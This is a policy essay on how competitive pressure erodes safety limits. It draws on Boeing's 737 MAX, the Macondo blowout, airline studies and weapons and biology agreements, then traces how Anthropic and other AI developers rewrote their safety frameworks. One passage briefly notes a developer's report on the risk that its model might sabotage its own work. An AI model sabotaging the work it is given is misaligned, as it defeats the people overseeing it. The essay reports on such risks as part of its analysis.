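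The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should have been a check on this, but it relied on Boeing employees to do part of its certification work. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules or their enforcement to their own advantage. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulations were inadequate.

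After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

Greed and fear of a rival explain this record better than habit does. Boeing had sold the aircraft with a promise about training before it finished the engineering, and every later safety question threatened that promise. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two the following year. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but Boeing's admission supports its central point.

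Even so, a company can hide a feature to avoid a training requirement without expecting the feature to kill people. Boeing's engineers seem to have believed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as a familiar problem and switch the system off. Commercial pressure gave the company a reason not to test that belief thoroughly. A frontier developer under similar pressure might stop asking questions that could delay a release, and so release a dangerous model without believing it was dangerous.

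### The decisions that saved time at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, gas surged out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, and each further day cost around $1 million.

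In *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission that investigated the spill listed decisions that had increased the risk when a safer alternative existed. Most of them saved time:

| Decision | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Use 6 centralizers, the devices that hold a pipe in the middle of the hole, instead of waiting for more | Better odds that cement would fill the space around the pipe evenly |
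| Pump the cement without waiting for stability tests or redesigning the mixture | A chance to discover that the mixture was unstable |
| Send home the crew who would have measured the cement | A direct check that it had sealed the well |
| Use leftover materials as a fluid between the heavy drilling mud and seawater | A cleaner pressure test, since the material may have blocked a pipe used in the test |
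| Add no further physical barriers before removing the mud | A backup if the cement at the bottom failed |
| Accept a pressure test with an unexplained reading | The last clear warning before the crew removed the mud |
| Bypass the measuring tanks and do other jobs at the same time | A reliable way to see that the well had begun to flow |

No single decision looked like a choice between lives and money. Halliburton had calculated that the well needed more centralizers, and BP flew 15 more to the rig, but the team didn't install them. A BP manager had objected that installation would take ten hours, and the team wrongly believed they were the wrong type. The commission couldn't establish that the missing centralizers had caused the cement to fail. BP's guidelines also called for the cement to reach 1,000 feet above the highest layer of oil or gas unless measurements confirmed the seal. The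 Macondo team feared that more cement would fracture the rock, so it planned for 500 feet, which met the federal rule.

The pressure test was the most serious failure. If the cement had sealed the well, pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after the crew released it, but it rose repeatedly, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew accepted a theory that the mud was distorting the reading, and declared success based on a second test on a different pipe. No federal rule at the time required the test or covered how to interpret it.

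The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, told a hearing that investigators had found no instance of anyone consciously choosing money over safety. The commission nevertheless stressed that many of the risky decisions had saved the companies time and money. But four years later a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found that BP had been grossly negligent and had acted in "conscious disregard of known risks".

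Schedule pressure explains this case best. Habit had less time to develop, since these decisions fell within a few days on one well, though years without a major blowout had probably made everybody less wary. Greed, in the sense of a cold calculation, is a poor explanation, because measuring the cement would have cost about $128,000 and the disaster cost BP more than $60 billion. But staff can save money in ways that put the whole company at risk even when its leaders haven't miscalculated.

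### Why small savings add up

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied accidents in complex systems, proposed a general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) in which an organisation works within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of safe operation.

Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push work roughly towards the third boundary, the limit of safe operation. People also vary how they work from day to day and keep the variations that save money or effort, so the organisation drifts towards that limit even if nobody intends to take a risk. Safety campaigns push the other way, but the pressures of cost and workload never stop.

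The drift is hard to notice because people get constant warnings about the first two boundaries and almost none about the third. A manager sees the accounts every month, and a tired worker feels the workload every day. Safeguards can make the third boundary even harder to see. If a system has several layers of protection, someone who skips one sees no ill effect because the others still work. Each person's shortcut may be safe only as long as nobody else takes one, as at Macondo.

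Rasmussen's organisations can cut safety without a rival and may not know they are doing it, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' ratchet. Competition still strengthens the push for efficiency by bringing bankruptcy closer.

Rasmussen's model describes forces but doesn't predict accident rates, so it can explain nearly any disaster afterwards. Rasmussen's practical advice is more useful. He thought stricter rules would not hold against constant pressure, and recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to recognise when they were close to it. For AI developers, that would mean tests precise enough to show how close a model is to being seriously dangerous.

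### Studies that do not start from a disaster

Studies of whole industries avoid the bias of disaster inquiries, which examine only failures. Vaughan notes that quantitative research has consistently linked competition and economic strain to rule-breaking, though it can't show how people decided to break rules.

One of the largest studies is *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), in which Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Private garages carry out these tests, and drivers want to pass. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them more reason to be lenient.

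This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety check, but the market was unusual in two ways. New York limited what garages could charge for a test, so they had less room to compete on price and more reason to compete on leniency. Customers also wanted the rule broken, because the pollution harmed other people. The AI market is similar where users want a model with fewer restrictions and strangers bear the risk, but less so where the user would be the first victim of a fault.

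In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. This suggests that financial strain can reduce safety even when customers would suffer from a crash, though poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

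Peter Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, found that accidents and incidents at American airlines were most likely when a company was close to its profit target, so risk didn't simply rise as profits fell. An airline near its target may have the most to gain from a small saving, because that saving can decide whether it meets the target. If AI companies behave similarly, the danger could be greatest when a few weeks' work might win the race, rather than when a company has no hope of winning.

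Airline deregulation is a broader test of whether competition makes an industry less safe. In 1978 the United States began letting airlines choose their own routes and fares. Competition increased and several large carriers went bankrupt, but accident rates continued their long decline, contrary to critics' predictions. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989) found a much higher risk of death per flight on jet carriers that entered the market after deregulation than on established ones, while Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) found no significant difference in safety between new and established airlines. Fatal crashes were so rare that a handful could change a study's result.

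The decline in accidents after airline deregulation shows that an industry can become fiercely competitive without becoming more dangerous. It doesn't prove that competition made flying safer, since better engines, navigation and training were reducing accidents anyway. Deregulation removed controls on prices and routes, but the FAA kept its power over safety.

### What made flying safe, and what AI shares

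US airlines competed hard yet went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Four conditions help explain this record.

Independent investigation is probably aviation's most important safeguard. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Flight recorders preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost, and American law keeps the board's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for investigators to concentrate on prevention. Pilots can also report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. Competitors therefore learn from each other's failures. Similar investigations would be possible in AI, because developers can record what their models do in great detail. Laws in California and the European Union require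 developers to report certain serious incidents, but a company's own report is weaker than an investigation by independent investigators who can demand its records.

Licensing is the second condition. A manufacturer needs approval for each aircraft design, an airline needs a certificate to operate and pilots need licences. A company can't legally gain time by skipping a required step, which removes part of the reward for racing. AI developers generally need no comparable approval to train a model or use it inside the company. The 737 MAX shows that licensing also depends on a regulator with enough expertise and independence to refuse approval. Vaughan recommends frequent visits by outside regulators, who may notice what insiders take for granted, but the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff shows that being close to the work isn't enough.

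Airlines and manufacturers are also liable for the deaths they cause, and passengers may avoid a carrier after a crash, but these penalties can be smaller than they seem. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) found that an airline lost only about 1% of its stock market value on average after a serious accident, partly because insurance covered much of the direct cost. Boeing lost far more, at least $20 billion, because regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Companies may therefore be restrained more by regulators who can stop a product than by lawsuits. AI companies face lawsuits too, but none could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

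The fourth condition is that crashes are visible. The aircraft's maker can usually be identified within hours, and the victims include the airline's own customers and crew. Airlines also fly so often that investigators can detect and correct a pattern of faults while the industry survives. AI has this advantage for everyday faults, which millions of users encounter and report, but not for the gravest risks. A model could help somebody plan an attack without the developer knowing, and the first loss of control might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Aviation also became safe partly by learning from thousands of deaths, so developers of dangerous AI would have to learn far more from near misses than airlines did.

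## Agreed limits between rivals in weapons and biology

Rival states have no authority above them that can stop them the way a regulator can ground an airline's aircraft, and scientists in different countries have only weak ones. Yet both states and scientists have sometimes agreed not to do something they were able to do. Four of these agreements resemble what AI developers would need: a halt to nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, a pause in genetic engineering in 1974 and 1975, and the understanding that nobody should yet edit the genes of a future child.

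### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), and public fear of fallout grew. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did the same. All three then rushed to finish their tests, and the United States carried out 13 in one week at the end of October.

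The moratorium rested on separate public statements, and its terms soon became unclear. The Soviet Union kept testing into November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the halt anyway. A year later, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced that the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to give notice. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* reports that the Soviet Union had said it would not test as long as the Western powers did not. France, which had promised nothing, then began testing. It was also unclear what counted as a test. *Hydronuclear experiments* reports that scientists at Los Alamos ran weapon safety experiments during the moratorium, and that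 some of these released a slight amount of nuclear energy.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in two months. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union had not tried to hide the tests but had spent many months secretly preparing for them. He reported that the tests had brought it substantial gains, especially in lighter warheads, but not superiority.

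The Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an American intelligence estimate that was secret at the time, gives two main motives for resuming the tests. Soviet military leaders wanted to develop new weapons, and Moscow wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin, which required the world to see the tests. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had expected bad publicity and accepted it.

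The Soviet Union did suffer consequences for breaking the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. According to *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, world reaction to the American tests was mild, partly because Moscow had broken the moratorium first. But the Soviet Union must have foreseen most of this. Kennedy pointed out that Khrushchev himself had said in 1960 that any country that broke the moratorium would force others to follow.

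Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium on nuclear testing without inspections. He argued that keeping American laboratories ready to test would not work, because top scientists would not keep preparing experiments that might never happen. A pause can therefore do the most harm to the side that follows it most closely.

Talks on a complete ban failed over inspections. By the end, Kennedy would consider as few as five a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In August 1963 the three governments instead signed a treaty that left underground tests legal but banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their territory.

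The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, but it was also easier to keep because a government that wanted a new warhead could still test it underground, at greater expense. Burr and Montford consider the treaty a success for public health but a failure as a curb on the arms race, since underground tests became routine. France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

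### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from Britain's draft. According to Cross (2021), American officials doubted that Moscow would ever admit inspectors, and the American negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement". A state that suspects a breach may ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

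The limit also depends on purpose, and the same laboratory can do either permitted or banned work. States may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful work, but the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) reaffirmed that using them for anything else violates the convention.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including plants that together could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. FAS's *Biological Weapons* estimates its staff at 25,000 to 32,000, while The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* puts the figure at 50,000.

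The military gain was doubtful. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969 and thought biological weapons had little military use. Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) offers other explanations for the Soviet expansion. The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still running a secret programme, and military planners may have believed it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for a backward field, reportedly said that the party would refuse to fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the expansion.

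Until mid-1971, American intelligence used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme, which may have strengthened the fear. Leitenberg, after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the reports did not affect the decision. But if Zilinskas is right about the wider distrust, a mistaken belief about a rival helped to break the agreement, and inspections of American laboratories could have corrected that belief.

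An anthrax outbreak near a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicion, but Western governments had no inside account until a senior scientist defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times in little over a year, without success. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed and promised to end it. Talks on inspecting Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996. An American government report quoted by The Washington Times (2025) alleges that Russia still has an offensive programme.

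The convention has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, and most may well comply, but it still has no system for verifying that they do. A working group is considering compliance and verification, among other subjects, and is due to hold its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

### The pause in genetic engineering

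In 1973 biologists put a gene for antibiotic resistance into a common gut bacterium, using recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that such work could accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. Many objected, but everyone observed the pause, according to Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

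Berg led the effort and isn't a neutral witness, and "everyone" can only mean scientists whose work others could see. The Soviet Union was by then secretly organising a programme to use the same techniques for weapons. But scientists who published had little to gain from a breach. They could easily have hidden an experiment in a closed laboratory, but they would have gained credit for it only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. They also had to wait only about seven months for the conference.

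The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Most of the roughly 150 scientists there agreed to resume work under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules matched precautions to the type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of this research in the United States, so it could enforce the rules by withholding funding.

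The rules included a procedure for amending them, and NIH relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was small. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. A company that loosens its own safety limits can cite this precedent, but NIH acted on evidence about the danger, and no single laboratory could change the rules to suit itself.

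The pause also never faced strong commercial pressure. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, did not open until 1976. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work as well for later disputes in biology, where economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreements are common.

### The first gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child can pass on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to produce a child this way until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of the hosts, and Chinese health regulations already prohibited the practice.

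In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born in China from embryos edited to resist HIV. A third child followed. The team had used forged documents to get past ethics review, according to Chinese state media reports cited in Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*. As with recombinant DNA, the scientist could gain recognition only by revealing the work, but He Jiankui seems to have hoped that the achievement would outweigh the offence. The court referred to "personal fame and gain" in its verdict, according to Times Higher Education's *Researcher behind 'gene-edited babies' given prison sentence* (2019).

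Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui's experiment, which produced gene-edited babies. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. He was also banned for life from work in reproductive medicine. The court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, according to Associated Press' *China convicts 3 researchers involved in gene-edited babies*. China had no specific criminal penalty for implanting an edited embryo until 2021. The punishment may deter others, but it came after the babies had been born.

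### What helped a limit hold

The 1963 treaty deserves its own row in a comparison, because it bound the same three rivals as the moratorium on different terms.

| Limit | Could others see a breach? | What did a breach offer? | What did it cost the violator? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Large tests, but not preparations | Better warheads and pressure over Berlin | Rivals resumed testing | For almost three years |
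| 1963 test ban | Yes | Little, since underground tests were legal | None of the three put it to the test | Yes, among the three |
| Biological weapons ban | Rarely | A secret arsenal and money for science | Diplomatic pressure, many years later | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Once somebody published | A lead of some months | Probably reputation | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
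| Norm against heritable editing | Once somebody announced it | Hope of fame | Prison, a fine and a ban | Until 2018 |

Neither of the limits that held required anyone to give up a large prize. The recombinant DNA pause was short, and the 1963 treaty still let countries develop warheads through underground testing. This is the most discouraging result for AI, where the prize may be enormous. But a small prize isn't enough to make a limit hold, since the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban for a doubtful military gain. Secrecy let it do so with little penalty, and people inside the system benefited even if the country didn't.

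Visibility helps only if exposure hurts the violator or lets others respond in time. It made the 1963 test ban treaty workable, but it did not deter the Soviet Union in 1961, when Soviet leaders wanted their tests to be seen. Rivals also need to see preparations, because a violator that has prepared in secret keeps a lead even if everyone else resumes as soon as they learn of the breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, hidden progress makes cheating more attractive for the same reason.

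The number of parties only partly explains whether an agreed limit holds. The nuclear test moratorium failed among three governments, while the recombinant DNA pause held across many laboratories. The number matters most when a single breach does irreversible harm. The United States could answer Soviet tests with its own, but once the gene-edited twins were born, no other laboratory could restore the norm.

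Penalties work best when people can predict them and would suffer from them. The Soviet Union expected the United States to respond with its own tests, but went ahead because it valued its own tests more than preventing American ones. He Jiankui seems to have suffered far more than any Soviet official, but few would have predicted the charge against him. Losing funding was a more practical threat in the 1970s, because laboratories depended on it every year.

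Clear limits leave less room for excuses. Moscow could point to French tests and to the American announcement that the moratorium had expired, and a weapons laboratory can claim to be working on vaccines. The DNA rules were clearer because they specified the precautions for each type of experiment. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated far better when they knew exactly where the danger began. But clarity alone didn't prevent the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, which plainly wasn't permitted research.

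These comparisons can suggest causes but can't isolate them, because several conditions changed together in every case. The four cases are also famous, and a different selection might favour another explanation. An undetected breach makes a limit look successful, so a hopeful observer in 1978 could still have believed that the biological weapons ban was working. None of the four cases shows whether limits hold among companies competing for customers.

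### Which cases AI resembles

People who expect limits on AI to hold can cite the small number of frontier developers and the hardware they need. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power companies know how much electricity they use, and only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. Companies are also easier to punish than superpowers, because courts can fine them and governments can close them. Most of them must eventually sell their models, so a forbidden release would be at least as public as a biologist's forbidden paper.

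One opposing argument is that AI developers have much more to gain from breaking a limit than biologists do from publishing a few months before their rivals. A developer can also profit from a dangerous model without releasing it, by using it to speed up its own research. Such a breach could be kept secret, like the Soviet weapons programme, rather than announced, as the twins were. As in biology, the same abilities can also serve different purposes. Those that help a model find and fix faults in software can help it attack software.

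Outside observers can learn some of what an AI developer is doing from its hardware, but not all of it. A large data centre, like a nuclear test in the atmosphere, is hard to hide. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, just as instruments may detect an underground explosion without being able to tell it from an earthquake. The chips could be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and satellite images and electricity bills don't reliably show which. Even an observer who knew that the developer was training a model wouldn't know how dangerous the model was, or whether the developer had put the promised safeguards in place.

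Settling such questions would require inspecting the site or obtaining trustworthy records from the chips. Developers might resist for the same reason Khrushchev did, since an inspector could learn how far ahead or behind they were. Hardware is also a poor guide to what happens after training, because modifying a finished model can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used to create it, and a thief can copy the model without building anything.

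Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training could also make the physical signs harder to detect. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 3,000 in five years.

The choice of limit therefore matters as much as the technology. A cap on the size of training runs most resembles the 1963 treaty, because outsiders could check at least part of a developer's compliance. A capability threshold is more like the biological weapons ban, because the evidence is inside the developer's own laboratory. But a cap could also repeat the treaty's main failure. Just as governments moved their tests underground, developers might turn to methods that need less computing power but could still produce the dangerous abilities.

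## How AI developers rewrote their safety lines

An AI developer can change its own safety lines whenever its leaders agree, whereas only the NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA. Several developers have done so since 2023. They usually publish both the old and the new wording, so anyone can check what changed, though the reasons they give need more careful reading.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

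In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It matched more capable models with stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it could meet the matching level. The blogger thezvi records in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some staff firmly defended this promise. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

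Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start, which the company later widened. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, traces the change. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would use it only after consulting governments. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The written promise therefore depended on rivals' behavior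 for 16 months, until Anthropic dropped it.

Other revisions were smaller. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated AI Safety Level 3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason concerned the danger and not its competitors, though the timing looks bad. The company thought the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

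Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the version it replaced:

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the exception | No general promise to pause |
| Effect of rivals | Anthropic starts from strict future safeguards and may loosen them if rivals lack them | Anthropic starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
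| Theft of a model by a state | Anthropic must be able to prevent it at higher capability thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | The threshold rises to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and making such a case is a recommendation |

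Anthropic gave up some promises about the future but kept every safeguard it already had. It also promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did.

One of those promises was a binding duty that Anthropic removed just before it was likely to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. It did not drop the subject entirely, since it had by then published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and version 3.0 added a category for this kind of danger.

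### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast of how its rivals would behave.

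Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had turned out far vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people. Similarly, cooperation among the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments collapsed when they did not know where the danger began.

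Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards seemed unachievable for a company acting alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy had put pressure on staff that distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect models against theft by states that soon without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have set the company back severely, so staff were under pressure to conclude that it had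 not.

This account deserves some weight because it is unflattering to Anthropic, but it also supports the change Karnofsky was defending, and he is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. If the account is right, a safety line that would be too damaging for a developer to respect may do harm before anyone crosses it, by making people reluctant to find out how close they are to it. Boeing had a similar reason not to look closely at MCAS. Removing the consequence is one remedy, but Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have taken the decision away from the people under pressure.

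Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Anthropic was in a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky argued that some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If so, only a government could restrain them. Karnofsky did think pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but wasn't confident of being able to specify them in advance.

### What replaced the promise

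Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and the more dangerous of its internal ones, and in it Anthropic must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If the explanation depends heavily on the risk that rivals already create, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to promote regulation.

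A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but states that they are not hard commitments. Some have still produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays for finding such weaknesses.

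Outside review is the most promising addition, but it is automatically required only if a Risk Report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Otherwise Anthropic must arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. In practice the company has gone further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August 2026 report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose whether it had done so.

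The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If competitors have such a model or are close to having one, it promises to wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make the same case. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, where competition puts the most pressure on safety. In several of the coordination games described earlier, moderate trust in a rival was enough to make restraint worthwhile, whereas the second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor in the race.

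Later versions did not restore the promise to pause. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and version 3.2 gave the trust its power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July 2026, narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

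By then Anthropic had reached the threshold. It told investors so on 10 November, basing the judgment on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Under the old policy, a model at a similar threshold would have needed the protection against states that Karnofsky thought impossible without a long halt. Anthropic therefore removed the promise about nine months before it might have had to keep it. The company could still choose to stop, and at the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

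### Competitor clauses at other developers

Anthropic was not alone in making its limits depend on its rivals. The first frameworks of OpenAI, in 2023, and Google DeepMind, in 2024, had no competitor clause. Both companies added one in early 2025, a few months after Anthropic broadened its own, and Meta's first framework had similar wording. Williams and colleagues quote the main versions published up to October 2025:

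| Developer | Date | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Security may change if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of less secure public models |
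| Meta | February 2025 | A threat counts as critical only if it "would not occur without this particular model" |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. It applies only if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or built a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind removed its broadest sentence in September 2025, but still described some of its measures as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopted them.

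Meta's definition of danger already includes the comparison, so Meta would have no exception to declare, while OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing a requirement.

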